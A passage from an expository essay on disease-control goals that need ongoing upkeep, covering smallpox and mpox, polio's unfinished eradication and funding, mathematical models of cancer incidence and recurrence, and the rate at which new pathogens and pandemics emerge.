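The amount of routine work has fallen. In 1968, US health workers gave 14.2 million smallpox vaccinations. Containment now involves two sites, and the size of a vaccine reserve depends on the size of outbreak a government wants to be ready for, not on the number of children born each year.

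Upkeep should also include the risk that the disease returns after people have lost their immunity. *Economic considerations for the eradication endgame* treats this risk, which may be large, as the cost of ending vaccination. The expected cost each year is the probability of a return multiplied by the damage it would do. If the probability were 1% a year, the damage would have to reach about $134 billion at late-1960s prices to cancel the savings. The expected cost is the most uncertain number in the comparison, because nobody knows the probability and a large epidemic in a population with almost no immunity could be very costly.

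### Mpox and the protection people lost

The smallpox vaccine contains vaccinia, a relative of the smallpox virus, and also protects against other viruses in the same family, including the one that causes mpox. When countries stopped vaccinating, each new generation grew up without that protection. The National Academies report that both monkeypox virus and vaccinia itself emerged as human pathogens after the smallpox programmes ended.

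Stopping smallpox vaccination was still right, given the size of the savings, but any calculation of the net benefit should subtract part of the harm from mpox. Smallpox preparedness has offset some of that harm, because when mpox spread, health workers used a vaccine and an antiviral drug developed for smallpox. The vaccine, MVA-BN, now has US approval for both diseases.

### Which diseases people can eradicate

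Few diseases share the features that made smallpox possible to eradicate. The main biological conditions are that the microbe has no reservoir outside people, health workers can find the cases, and an available intervention reliably stops transmission.

A disease can be eradicated only if its microbe has no reservoir, meaning a place where it can survive and multiply while no person is ill. The Rockefeller Foundation set out to eradicate yellow fever in 1915, and transmission in the Americas seemed to have stopped by 1928. But cases reappeared, and by 1932 it was clear that the virus was surviving in animals and reinfecting people. A later campaign to remove the mosquito that carries the disease had largely succeeded outside the United States by 1961, but by the 1980s the mosquito was again established in Central and South America. Tetanus also fails the condition for eradication, because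 its reservoir is in soil.

People can also be a reservoir. Someone with tuberculosis or hepatitis B may stay infectious for many years, so health workers would have to keep watch until the last such person had recovered or died. Infections without symptoms also make eradication harder, because health workers cannot isolate patients or vaccinate their contacts without knowing who is infected.

An intervention can eradicate a disease only if it works even in the least favourable place. WHO began a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955, mainly by spraying houses with DDT. The campaign spent more than $2 billion, over six times the cost of the smallpox campaign, and failed. Measles has a good vaccine and no animal reservoir, but Miller and colleagues, writing in the mid-2000s, considered its eradication unlikely because it is so contagious.

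Eradication does not require a vaccine. Guinea worm disease has none, but people catch the parasite by drinking contaminated water, so health workers can stop transmission by providing safe water and treating patients. By 2016, reported cases had fallen to 25. Fitzpatrick, Sankara and colleagues (2017), in *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game*, noted that the cost per case was by then higher than ever before.

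### Polio and the last few cases

The World Health Assembly resolved to eradicate polio in 1988, when the disease was paralysing about 1,000 children a day. By 2003, vaccination campaigns had reduced that number to below four a day, but 23 years later polio still occurs. Several of its features make it harder to eradicate than smallpox.

| Feature | Smallpox | Polio |
|---|---|---|
| Finding cases | Everyone infected had a recognisable rash | Many infections cause no symptoms, and wild virus once circulated in Sudan for over three years without detection |
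| Speed of spread | Slow | Much more contagious |
| Vaccine | One dose, no refrigeration, protection for at least 5 to 10 years | Oral drops in repeated campaigns, or injections that cost more |
| Risk from the vaccine virus | Complications in a small number of people | The virus can spread, regain the ability to paralyse and cause outbreaks |

Wild poliovirus, which does not come from a vaccine, now circulates continuously only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The yearly number of wild cases worldwide has risen and fallen without reaching zero. From 2018 to 2025, the counts were 33, 176, 140, 6, 30, 12, 99 and 52 (WHO, 2026). Afghanistan and Pakistan had confirmed 60 cases in 2026 by early December (Rahmati, 2026, *Afghanistan and Pakistan Record 60 Polio Cases in 2026*).

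Polio cases are falling in Pakistan and rising in Afghanistan. Pakistan had 31 cases in 2025 and had reported 11 in 2026 by the start of December, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case of 2026* (2026). Afghanistan had 21 in 2025 and 42 in 2026 by 23 October. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports that Afghan health authorities blame the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan.

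The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership that includes WHO and the Gates Foundation, had a budget of $1.1 billion in 2025, or about $21 million for each of that year's 52 wild cases. The cost per case is so high because spending depends on how many children need vaccine rather than how many have polio. GPEI vaccinated 440 million children in 2025, at about $2.50 each if the whole budget is counted. Pakistan's next campaign aims to reach more than 45 million children, about 4 million for every case the country has had this year. If campaigns covered only places with recent cases, the virus could return to other places.

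Funding is shrinking while the number of children to protect remains high. Devex's *Global polio coalition braces for 30% budget cut* puts the 2026 budget at $786 million and the funding gap up to 2029 at $1.7 billion. Reuters reported that donors pledged $1.9 billion in December 2025, but the United Kingdom has since announced it will end its funding for the initiative.

The target date has moved repeatedly. In 2004 the programme expected to reach zero cases around 2005. GPEI (2016) put the price of a later plan, for 2013 to 2018, at $5.5 billion. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* gives the current targets as stopping the spread of wild virus in 2026 and ending outbreaks of type 2 vaccine-derived virus by 2028. With less than a month of the year left and new cases still appearing, the programme will almost certainly miss the 2026 target.

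Vaccine-derived virus comes from the oral vaccine, which contains live, weakened poliovirus. Vaccinated children excrete this virus and can pass it on, which helps to immunise people whom the campaigns miss. But where many people are unvaccinated, it can keep spreading and change until it causes paralysis again. GPEI's *Polio This Week* (2026) lists 64 vaccine-derived cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 19 in South Sudan for the year to 7 October 2026, together about twice the 40 wild cases recorded worldwide.

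These outbreaks put the savings from eradication in doubt. Stopping the oral vaccine would remove the source of new vaccine-derived virus, but virus already circulating could spread among children born afterwards. In a 2004 WHO model, the chance of an outbreak within two years of stopping the vaccine worldwide was more than 60%. Some people with immune disorders also excrete vaccine virus for months or years, often without symptoms, and doctors have had no treatment that stops it.

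*Stop! The Polio Vaccination Cessation Game* (Barrett, 2013) describes three options for countries once wild polio is gone: continue with the oral vaccine, continue with the injected vaccine (which contains killed virus and cannot cause outbreaks), or stop vaccinating. Only stopping brings savings, which economists around 2004 expected to be $1.5 billion a year worldwide, or $50 billion in present value at a 3% discount rate. On those figures, eradication would be worth the money even if it took another 36 years at $786 million a year, provided that it succeeded and countries could then safely stop vaccinating.

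Miller and colleagues doubted that countries could stop vaccinating against polio once every case of the wild virus had been eliminated. They expected richer countries to keep using the injected vaccine and poorer ones the oral vaccine. In that case, each new generation would still have to be vaccinated.

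## Keeping cancer from arising and from coming back

Most cancers do not spread from person to person, so people cannot eradicate them by breaking every chain of infection, as they did with smallpox and could do with polio. A cancer grows from one of the patient's own cells and dies with the patient, so preventing one person's cancer does not protect anyone else. New cancers will keep arising as long as people have children and grow old.

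*Global cancer statistics 2024* (2026), from WHO's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), puts the number of new cancer cases in 2024 at 20.6 million. At current rates, one person in five develops cancer at some point, so about 26 million of the roughly 130 million babies born each year will eventually develop it.

### How the risk rises with age

A normal cell becomes cancerous only after several separate changes, most of them mutations in its DNA. *Cancer and ageing in mice and men*, a 1970s paper, treats each change as permanent and passed on to all the cell's descendants. The share of altered cells in a tissue therefore grows as a person ages. Unless it inherited such a mutation, a baby starts with almost no altered cells.

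The standard mathematical version of this idea is the Armitage–Doll model. Suppose that a cell needs *k* changes to become cancerous, and that each change has a small, constant probability *u* of happening in a given year. After *t* years, the chance that one particular change has happened is about *ut*, and the chance that *k* − 1 of them have happened is about (*ut*)^(*k*−1). The last change then has to happen too, at a rate of *u* a year. If the changes must come in a fixed order, only one of the (*k* − 1)! possible orders of the earlier changes counts. For a tissue with *N* cells at risk, this gives

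incidence at age *t* ≈ *N* × *u*^*k* × *t*^(*k*−1) ÷ (*k* − 1)!

Incidence therefore rises as age to the power *k* − 1. If *k* is 7, it rises as the sixth power of age, and an 80-year-old has 64 times the yearly risk of a 40-year-old.

Armitage and Doll (1954), in *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis*, tested the idea on cancer deaths among people aged 25 to 74 in England and Wales in 1950 and 1951. They used deaths as a stand-in for new cases. If the death rate rises as a power of age, plotting both on logarithmic scales gives a straight line whose slope is that power. The slopes were between 4.97 and 6.48 for cancers of the stomach, colon, rectum and pancreas in both sexes, and of the oesophagus in men, which fits six or seven changes.

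Cancers of the lung, bladder, prostate, breast, ovary and womb fit the line less well. Armitage and Doll attributed this to causes whose strength varies over time, such as hormones and smoking. In their model, a cause of the first change does most harm early in life, because the altered cells then have decades to go through the remaining changes. For a cause of the last change, only the current level of exposure matters.

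Prevention can therefore take a long time to work. *Single rate-limiting event of carcinogenesis* (Yasui and Liu, 2025) reports that lung cancer incidence rises as roughly the fourth power of the number of years someone has smoked, then stays about level after they stop. Someone who quits avoids a steep further increase but keeps much of the risk already built up. Even if every outside cause of cancer disappeared, people's cells would still carry changes from past exposure.

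### What the model leaves out

The sixth-power pattern does not prove that cancer needs seven changes. Armitage and Doll pointed out that fewer would be enough if one became more likely with age. They also noted that coronary thrombosis and stomach ulcers increase with age in a similar way, and they doubted that all these diseases shared one mechanism. Three years later they proposed a different model in *A Two-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis in Relation to the Age Distribution* (1957). Using an extended model, Yasui and Liu fitted pancreatic cancer rates in American women about equally well with 7, 10 or 13 changes.

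The power law also fails at both ends of life. Some cancers are more common in people under 25 than it predicts. In old age, incidence peaks at around 80 and approaches zero after 100, according to *Profound synchrony of age-specific incidence rates and tumor suppression*. The figures for centenarians are higher, though, if they include tumours found only at autopsy.

Another difficulty is that healthy tissue contains many cells that are partway to cancer. Yasui and Liu cite a study that found an average of 13 precancerous growths per cubic centimetre of pancreas. At that density an adult would have hundreds, yet few people develop pancreatic cancer. Evidently, most cells that acquire some of the changes that lead to cancer never acquire the rest, or something in the body stops them.

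An individual's risk may not keep rising either. After a woman has had cancer in one breast, the yearly risk in the other breast stays high and roughly constant for decades, whatever her age at the first diagnosis. Yasui and Liu found the same pattern in US records of people who had cancer in one kidney. If these people's cells were still accumulating the changes needed for cancer, the risk should increase.

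Yasui and Liu suggest that competition between cells explains the plateau. As people age, a few successful families of cells take over a tissue, and the number of cells that are one change away from cancer stops growing. Incidence in the whole population can still rise with age, because more people reach their own plateau. In one version of their fit for pancreatic cancer, about 2.6% of women reach a constant risk of 0.5% a year at 65, another 5.7% at 75 and another 11.4% at 85, while the rest never reach it. A plateau of 1% a year with groups half as large fits equally well, so we can't tell from the population figures alone how high an individual's risk becomes.

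In both accounts, making the last change ten times rarer would cut incidence about tenfold almost at once. Slowing the early changes would take decades to have its full effect.

### Copying errors and outside causes

Some of the mutations that cause cancer come from tobacco smoke and other outside causes, a few are inherited, and others are errors cells make when copying their DNA. A human stem cell makes about three such errors each time it divides, even in a perfectly clean environment. If copying errors cause most cancers, removing outside causes can prevent only a limited share of them.

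In 2017 a team at Johns Hopkins University compared 17 types of cancer across 69 countries. Tissues whose stem cells divide more often had more cancer, with a median correlation of 0.80. The team then used British data on 32 types of cancer to estimate the sources of driver mutations, which push a cell towards cancer. It attributed 66% of them to copying errors, 29% to the environment and 5% to inheritance.

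Critics objected to both parts of this work. Science News' *Random mutations play large role in cancer, study finds* quotes the cancer researcher Anne McTiernan, who thought the team had mistaken a correlation for a cause. *Evaluating intrinsic and non-intrinsic cancer risk factors* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) argues that outside causes could produce the same correlation, because the mutations they induce also depend on cell division. *A research note regarding "Variation in cancer risk among tissues"* adds that differences between organs reveal little about differences between groups of people. The colon may have more cancer than the brain because its cells divide more, but that would not explain why one country has more colon cancer than another.

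Wu and colleagues also object to how the Hopkins team reached 66%. The team subtracted the known environmental and inherited shares from 100% and assigned the remainder to copying errors, so any undiscovered cause counts as a copying error. For lung cancer, the share of mutations due to copying errors is 33.4% by this method and 3.6% by Wu and colleagues' own.

Wu and colleagues used mutational signatures, which are patterns that particular processes leave in DNA. Ultraviolet light, for example, tends to change one DNA letter where two letters of a certain kind are side by side. Researchers had identified more than 30 signatures, and two of them accumulated steadily with age in most cancers, as copying errors should. Wu and colleagues attributed those two to copying errors and the rest to other causes, and concluded that copying errors alone explain at most 10–30% of cancers. But researchers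 had linked only ten of the signatures to known mutagens, so this method attributes most unexplained mutations to causes other than copying errors, while the Hopkins method does the opposite. Some of those other causes, such as hormones and metabolism, are also inside the body, and people can only partly change them.

### A share of mutations is not a share of cases

The two sides disagree less than their figures of 66% and 10–30% suggest, because the first is a share of mutations and the second is a share of cases. Suppose a lung cancer needs three driver mutations, and a patient has two from copying errors and one from tobacco smoke. Copying errors caused two thirds of the mutations, but the patient would not have developed that cancer without the smoke.

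Wu and colleagues give a formula for the share of cases in which copying errors supplied every driver mutation. If copying errors account for a share *p* of the mutations and a cancer needs *n* of them, then

share of cases from copying errors alone = *p*^*n*.

With the Hopkins figure of 66% and three mutations, the formula gives 0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66, or 29% of cases, which is within the critics' range. The formula assumes that mutations from different sources are mixed evenly among patients. If copying errors instead caused all the mutations in two thirds of patients and none in the rest, they alone would account for two thirds of cases. The true share is probably between these two figures.

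The Hopkins team made the same distinction. The next table compares its mutation estimates with the shares of cases that Cancer Research UK, a charity, considers preventable.

| Cancer | Cases that people could prevent | Driver mutations from copying errors |
|---|---|---|
| Lung adenocarcinoma | 89% | 35% |
| Pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma | 37% | 77% |
| Prostate cancer | Almost none | 95% |
| All cancers in the UK | 42% | 66% |

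Another way to estimate the preventable share is to start from the known causes and leave mutations out of it. If a share *P* of the population meets some cause, and the cause multiplies a person's risk by *R*, the share of cases due to it is

*P*(*R* − 1) ÷ (1 + *P*(*R* − 1)).

If 20% of people smoked and smoking multiplied the risk of some cancer by 11, for example, smoking would account for two thirds of the cases. *Global and regional cancer burden attributable to modifiable risk factors* (2026), an IARC study, used this kind of calculation and related methods for 30 causes in 185 countries. To allow for the delay between exposure and disease, it combined cancer cases from 2022 with exposure data from around 2012.

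These causes accounted for 7.1 million of 18.7 million new cases, or 37.8%. Smoking caused 15.1% of all cases, infections 10.2% and alcohol 3.2%. The combined share was higher in men (45.4%) than in women (29.7%). IARC expects the true share to be higher because it left out some foods, synthetic hormones and pesticides for lack of data. It also gave no formal margins of error and assumed that each cause raises risk by about the same factor everywhere.

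Keeping these causes away is a maintenance goal because every year another group of teenagers reaches the age at which people start smoking. WHO and IARC's *WHO calls for urgent action* (2026) reports that tobacco use has fallen by 27% since 2010, which has contributed to fewer cases of lung cancer in some regions. But IARC projects 34.4 million new cancer cases in 2050, two thirds more than in 2024.

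### Cervical cancer

Cervical cancer is the clearest example of a cancer whose main cause people can remove. *Four in ten cancers are preventable, says WHO* (Joi, 2026) attributes almost all cases to the human papillomavirus (HPV), which spreads through sexual contact. A vaccine prevents infection with the most dangerous types. In England, cervical cancer rates were 87% lower among women offered the vaccine at age 12 or 13 than among women born too early to receive it. The women offered the vaccine were still in their twenties, so the figure does not yet cover the ages at which the disease is most common.

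Screening can also reduce the number of new cases by letting doctors find and remove precancerous tissue. Many other programmes mainly find cancers earlier, which saves lives without lowering incidence.

WHO's strategy to "eliminate" cervical cancer defines elimination as fewer than 4 new cases per 100,000 women a year. Its 2030 targets are for countries to vaccinate 90% of girls by age 15, screen 70% of women and treat 90% of those who have precancer or cancer. With about 4 billion women and girls in the world, that rate would mean up to 160,000 cases a year, compared with about 660,000 in 2022. Meeting the threshold everywhere would therefore cut cases by roughly three quarters, which the Dahlem workshop's definitions would class as control rather than elimination.

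Vaccination would have to continue afterwards, because HPV would still be circulating and tens of millions of girls reach the age for vaccination every year. Since HPV infects only people, the world might one day eradicate the types that cause cancer, and vaccination could then stop. But eradication would be difficult, because the infection usually has no symptoms and can last for years, and the broadest vaccine in common use covers seven of the twelve high-risk types that IARC lists. Infections cause 10.2% of cancers, and eradicating these HPV types would end the need for prevention for only part of that share.

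### From 20 million cases to fewer than one

Suppose the goal is fewer than one new case of cancer a year in the whole world. Starting from 20.6 million cases, incidence would have to fall by a factor of more than 20 million. One way to picture this is to count tenfold defences, meaning measures that each prevent nine of every ten cases that would otherwise occur. If the defences work independently, two of them leave one case in 100 and three leave one in 1,000. The number required is

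tenfold defences = log₁₀(current yearly cases ÷ target yearly cases).

For 20.6 million cases and a target of one, the formula gives 7.3. For the 34.4 million cases that IARC projects for 2050, it gives 7.5, so a larger and older population makes the goal only slightly harder. The next table applies the formula to the prevention estimates above.

| What people prevent | Cases left each year | Equivalent in tenfold defences |
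|---|---|---|
| All cases due to IARC's 30 causes | 12.8 million | 0.2 |
| All except those from copying errors alone, if these are 30% | 6.2 million | 0.5 |
| All except those from copying errors alone, if these are 10% | 2.1 million | 1.0 |
| All but one case | 1 | 7.3 |

The dispute about copying errors matters a great deal for public health, since the difference between 10% and 30% is about 4 million people a year. It matters much less for a goal of zero cancer. Even if the critics are right and people could remove every cause other than copying errors, reaching that goal would still take more than six additional defences, each cutting the risk tenfold.

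Reducing incidence by a factor of 20 million would be easier if cancer really needs several changes. In the Armitage–Doll model, incidence depends on *u*^*k*, where *u* is the rate of each change and *k* is the number of changes needed. With seven changes, making each one 11 times rarer would reduce incidence by a factor of 11⁷, or about 19.5 million. With only three, each would have to become about 270 times rarer.

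Regular repair could also have a large effect. If a treatment every ten years removed or repaired all the cells that had started on the way to cancer, a 70-year-old's risk in the model with seven changes would never exceed a ten-year-old's. That is 7⁶, or about 118,000, times lower than the risk without treatment. Treating people every five years would take twice as many treatments and make the risk another 64 times lower. With the present population, that would mean about 1.6 billion treatments a year, a number that would stay level for as long as the population did.

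No such treatment exists, and the calculation extends the model beyond the evidence. Precancerous cells are so common in healthy tissue that the treatment might have to replace much of an organ. It would also do little for childhood cancers, which do not follow the power law. About 400,000 people under 20 develop cancer each year, so preventing every adult case would reduce the total number of cases only about fiftyfold.

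The assumption that defences are independent is just as important. In 2024 about one person in 400 developed cancer. If only 400 people in the world went without any protection, they would have about one case a year, which is the entire allowance. If one person in 1,000 refused all medical care or lived where no clinic could reach them, that group would have about 20,000 cases a year, however well the defences worked for everyone else. A single event, such as a war that closes the clinics, could also disable all the defences at once.

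Even if cancer averaged one case a year, cases would arrive at random, and there would be a 63% chance of at least one in any given year. For a 99% chance of a year without cancer, the average would have to be about 0.01 cases, which takes 9.3 defences that each cut the average tenfold. A 99% chance of a century without cancer takes 11.3. Each tenfold increase in the period the goal covers adds only one defence.

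### Large animals and the limits of biology

Some cancer risk may be impossible to remove. The Hopkins team argued that DNA copying errors cannot fall to zero, because perfect copying is incompatible with basic principles of evolution. The team thought people might still reduce these errors, for instance by giving cells more efficient repair genes. A lower limit on errors does not by itself determine how low cancer incidence can go, because a cell needs several changes to become cancerous and the body can destroy cells that have begun to go wrong.

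Comparing species gives some idea of how well bodies can prevent cancer. A person has at least 1,000 times as many cells as a mouse and lives about 30 times as long. If the cells of both species were equally vulnerable and needed seven changes to become cancerous, the Armitage–Doll formula would give an old person 1,000 × 30⁶, or about 730 billion, times the yearly risk of an old mouse. But old mice often develop cancer, and people do not have a higher yearly risk. Large, long-lived animals have far less cancer than their size and lifespan would suggest, which biologists call Peto's paradox, after the epidemiologist Richard Peto.

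Evolution must therefore have made human cells much harder to turn cancerous, by a factor far greater than the 20 million needed to bring human cancer close to zero. Making each of the seven changes 50 times rarer in human cells than in mouse cells could account for the whole factor, without any single very powerful defence. Intestinal cells gain about 800 mutations a year in mice and about 47 in people, a 17-fold difference. By the same formula, this lower mutation rate would explain a factor of about 400 million, leaving a factor of nearly 2,000 for other defences to explain.

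Elephants have about 20 copies of TP53, a gene that helps to stop damaged cells from dividing, while people have one. Elephant cells self-destruct more readily when their DNA is damaged, and cancer seems to cause a smaller share of deaths in elephants than in people. Compton and colleagues compared autopsies of 292 vertebrate species in 2025 and found that larger animals had somewhat more cancer than smaller ones, but the difference was much smaller than the simple formula predicts.

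The animal cancer rates compared here do not establish that a population of billions could be free of cancer, or how low its rate could go. Natural selection only weakly favours preventing cancers that would occur after most animals have died of something else, so evolved defences probably fall well short of what biology permits. Stronger defences can also have drawbacks. For example, tissues might wear out sooner if cells killed themselves too readily.

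### Cancers that come back

People who have had cancer need protection from its return as well as from new cancers. Before surgeons remove a tumour, some of its cells may have spread to the bones, liver or lungs. They can stay there for years without growing enough for anyone to detect. If they start growing again, the patient has a distant recurrence, which is usually much harder to cure than the original tumour.

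*20-Year Risks of Breast-Cancer Recurrence after Stopping Endocrine Therapy at 5 Years* (Pan, Gray and colleagues, 2017) measured how long this danger lasts. It combined 88 trials of women with breast cancers that respond to oestrogen. All the women were due to take hormone-blocking drugs for five years and then stop. After the five years, 62,923 of them had no sign of cancer. The table gives the percentage of these women who would have a distant recurrence over the next 15 years, by the tumour's size and the number of lymph nodes it had reached at diagnosis.

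| Tumour diameter | No lymph nodes | 1–3 lymph nodes | 4–9 lymph nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 cm | 13% | 20% | 34% |
| More than 2 cm, up to 5 cm | 19% | 26% | 41% |

The women's risk hardly declined with time. Among those whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes, 1.0% a year had a distant recurrence between years 5 and 10, and 1.1% a year between years 10 and 20. The rate fell much only in women with four to nine affected nodes, from 3.9% to 2.8%. A constant risk of 1% a year leaves 0.99¹⁵, or 86%, of women free of recurrence after 15 years, close to the 87% that Pan and colleagues found for small tumours that had not spread to the nodes. At that constant risk, a woman who has stayed well for 15 years is about as likely to have a recurrence in the next year as she was ten years earlier.

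In MDLinx's *Breast cancer recurrence remains after anti-estrogen therapy*, Pan called it "remarkable that breast cancer can remain dormant for so long". *Reductions in recurrence in women with early breast cancer entering clinical trials* cites Danish records in which the risk of recurrence continued for up to 32 years after diagnosis.

The figures may be somewhat too high for women who complete treatment today, because many of the women in the trials were diagnosed before 2000, some stopped taking the drugs early, and treatment has improved since. But Pan and colleagues also estimate that the trials missed 5–10% of distant recurrences, which would have lowered the figures. They doubt that newer treatments would change the overall pattern.

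Taking the drugs for longer reduces the risk further, but they can cause joint pain and menopausal symptoms and, more rarely, broken bones or blood clots in the lungs. Suppose another year of treatment would cut a 1% risk of distant recurrence by a third. Doctors would have to treat 300 women for that year to prevent one recurrence, and the other 299 would risk the side effects without that benefit. More treatment can therefore be worse for a patient even when it is free.

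Better tests could limit preventive treatment to the people who need it. Tumours release fragments of DNA into the blood, and after surgery these fragments can reveal cancer that scans miss. The Australian DYNAMIC trial used such a test in patients with stage II colon cancer, which has grown into or through the bowel wall but has not reached the lymph nodes. Doctors gave chemotherapy to patients in the tested group only if their blood contained tumour DNA, and decided in the usual way for the other group. In the tested group, 15% of patients had chemotherapy, compared with 28% in the other group. After two years, 93.5% of the tested group and 92.4% of the other group were alive without recurrence.

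A clear test means only that any remaining cancer cells were too few to detect, so a patient with dormant cells could test negative for years and still relapse.

### When patients can stop treatment

Chronic myeloid leukaemia is a blood cancer that depends on one abnormal gene. Since 2001 doctors have treated it with drugs such as imatinib, which block the protein the gene produces. With these drugs, many patients live about as long as other people. Doctors at first expected patients to take a pill every day for life.

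The French STIM trial tested whether some of these patients could stop taking imatinib. It enrolled 100 people who had taken the drug for years and had had no detectable leukaemia in their blood for at least two years. Six months after stopping, 43% were still free of molecular recurrence, meaning that blood tests had not detected the abnormal gene again, and 38% were after five years. Most recurrences came within the first six months, and about 88% of the people without a recurrence by then still had none at five years.

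In EURO-SKI, a larger European trial with more than 700 patients and less strict entry rules, 61% were free of recurrence after six months and 46% after three years. In both trials, nearly all the patients whose leukaemia returned controlled it again by restarting the drugs. Both trials accepted only people with a long and deep remission, so the share of all patients with this leukaemia who can stop the drugs is smaller than these figures.

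Patients who stop taking their daily drug still need blood tests, frequently in the first year and then usually about every three months. Some people who stay well still have traces of the abnormal gene in their blood, and late recurrences do happen. For many other cancers, including most testicular cancers, the risk of recurrence becomes so small after several years that doctors end routine checks as well.

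For the population, what matters is both how many people fall ill and how long each of them needs care. When the number of new patients is steady,

people under care = new patients each year × average years of care.

With 20.6 million new patients a year, 412 million people would be under care at any time if care lasted an average of 20 years. If a better treatment cut the average to five years, the total would fall to 103 million. Each patient would eventually finish care, but new patients would replace them, so the total would stay at 103 million until incidence fell.

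Estimates of what it would cost to end cancer can leave this out. In *The Economic Value of Eliminating Cancer*, Philipson, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate that ending cancer deaths in the United States would be worth $197 trillion between 2030 and 2064. They count only deaths, so their scenario allows any number of new cases. They also assume that the benefits of a ten-year programme costing $500 billion to $900 billion would continue until 2064 at no further cost, which treats a maintenance goal as a one-off goal.

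About 2 million Americans develop cancer each year. If each of them needed treatment costing $100,000, the bill from 2040 to 2064 would be $5 trillion, several times the cost of the original programme. Leaving out this bill makes the programme look much cheaper than it would be. The benefits would still far exceed the cost, because preventing all cancer deaths is worth about $6.3 trillion a year at Philipson and colleagues' value of $580,000 per year of life.

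## Guarding against new and changing pathogens

Protection against new pathogens requires some new research each time one appears, as well as continued delivery, monitoring and response. Even a complete understanding of every disease that existed in 2018 would not have provided a vaccine against COVID-19. The virus came to light only at the turn of 2020, and by May 2023 it had caused seven million official deaths and about 28 million excess deaths, according to Cullinan (2026), in *As Global Pandemic Approach Flounders, Experts Offer Blueprint To Protect All Citizens*. With measles or cancer, people can in principle finish the science, after which only delivery, monitoring and response would have to continue.

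Researchers can usually build on earlier work. The US company Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, because studies of related coronaviruses had already shown which protein to copy. Testing and manufacturing took most of the rest of the year.

New threats can come from animals, from the evolution of microbes that people already carry, and from deliberate or accidental release.

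### How often new diseases appear

*Global trends in emerging infectious diseases* (Jones, Patel and colleagues, 2008) counted 335 "emergence events" between 1940 and 2004, or about five a year. An event was the first cluster of human cases of a disease that was new, newly resistant to a drug or newly on the increase. Animals were the source of 60% of the events, and 72% of those came from wild animals, or slightly more than two a year.

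The number of events rose over time and peaked in the 1980s, when HIV left many people more vulnerable to other infections. Doctors were also getting better at finding new diseases, but Jones and colleagues still found a rise after adjusting for reporting effort, which they measured by the number of articles published each year in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases*.

The work of responding to new diseases grows every year if they really are arriving faster, but it may stay level if they only seem to be. *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026* cites an estimate by Meadows and colleagues that the number of serious spillovers (infections that pass from animals to people) increases by about 5% a year and deaths from them by 8.7%. At 5% a year, the number of spillovers would double about every 14 years.

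Von Agris, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Deal?*, dispute this. They point out that genetic sequencing and rapid tests did not exist at the start of the period, so health workers would have missed many outbreaks they would record today. The increase in deaths also depends heavily on two Ebola outbreaks. By their count, Ebola and the related Marburg virus caused 15,771 of the 17,232 deaths in the data, or 92%.

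Statistics may not be able to settle the dispute. *Distinguishing True Spillover Trends from Surveillance Bias in Detected Cases* (Gilbertson, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three methods could recover the true rate of spillover from artificial data in which that rate was known. All three could show an increase when the true rate was steady. When applied to 27 years of data on rabies in South African cattle, independent methods all showed a decline, but their estimates of its speed differed more than threefold.

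Researchers have also revised their view of where new diseases arise. Most of the events that Jones and colleagues recorded were in rich countries such as the United States and Japan, though they predicted that the risk of new diseases from wildlife was higher in the tropics. In *The anthropogenic fingerprint on emerging infectious diseases* (2026), Gibb, Ryan and colleagues, including Jones, compiled 58,319 outbreak records for 32 diseases and found that apparent hotspots mostly reflect where people detect and report outbreaks. After correcting for this, they found more risk where people and livestock live beside broken-up forest. The effects of other suspected causes, including deforestation and a warming climate, varied widely between diseases, so no single measure would prevent them all.

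Most spillovers lead nowhere, because the microbe spreads poorly between people. The number of pandemics depends on two things:

pandemics per year = spillovers per year × chance that a spillover leads to sustained worldwide spread.

*Host jumps need not be common just because spillover is* (Yuksel and Mideo, 2026) discusses new work that challenges the view that the pathogens that spill over most often are the likeliest to cause a pandemic. If a virus has infected people thousands of times without becoming established, that is some evidence that it can't, and no such evidence exists for a virus that has never infected anyone.

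### The yearly chance of a very large epidemic

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, estimated the hazard from historical records. They collected 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945 and left out those that vaccines or effective treatments had ended. For the 182 with known death tolls, they calculated

intensity = deaths ÷ (world population × duration in years).

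They then combined the spread of intensities with the number of epidemics that began each year from 2000 to 2019. The table gives their results for three intensity levels. The last column is based on a constant yearly chance.

| Epidemic at least as intense as | Deaths per 1,000 people per year | Average wait | Yearly chance | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 as it happened | 0.33 | 59 years | 1.7% | 82% |
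| COVID-19 if nobody had tried to slow it | 2.63 | 209 years | 0.5% | 38% |
| The influenza of 1918–1920 | 5.7 | 400 years | 0.25% | 22% |

Marani and colleagues' method gives an 82% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in one's lifetime. Their summary gives 38%, but that figure assumes eight times as many deaths as occurred.

The likelihood of an epidemic falls slowly as its intensity rises. In the upper part of the range, an epidemic ten times as intense is still about one-fifth as likely. Marani and colleagues add that the yearly chance of a very large epidemic could triple in the coming decades if diseases emerge three times as often. This projection depends on an upward trend in disease emergence, which is disputed.

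A later estimate is somewhat higher. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated many possible epidemics and put the chance of one as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3% a year. They estimate that respiratory pandemics will kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. They call their estimates a lower bound because they left out bacteria, diseases that insects carry, pathogens unknown to science, and deliberate or accidental release.

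Von Agris and colleagues object that the 2.5 million comes almost entirely from catastrophes larger than any since modern antibiotics arrived. A rough calculation supports them on the arithmetic, since a 2–3% yearly chance of 28 million deaths averages only 560,000 to 840,000 deaths a year. Most of the 2.5 million must therefore come from events much deadlier than COVID-19. It is less clear whether such events are still possible. Antibiotics would now save many of the people who died of bacterial pneumonia in 1918, but they don't work against viruses.

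### Influenza and the yearly update

Known pathogens also change. Influenza viruses make frequent errors when copying their genes, and a variant that antibodies recognise less well can infect more people. Vaccine makers therefore have to keep revising vaccines that worked the year before. WHO recommends strains for the northern winter in February and for the southern winter in September, because manufacturers need about six months to produce the doses.

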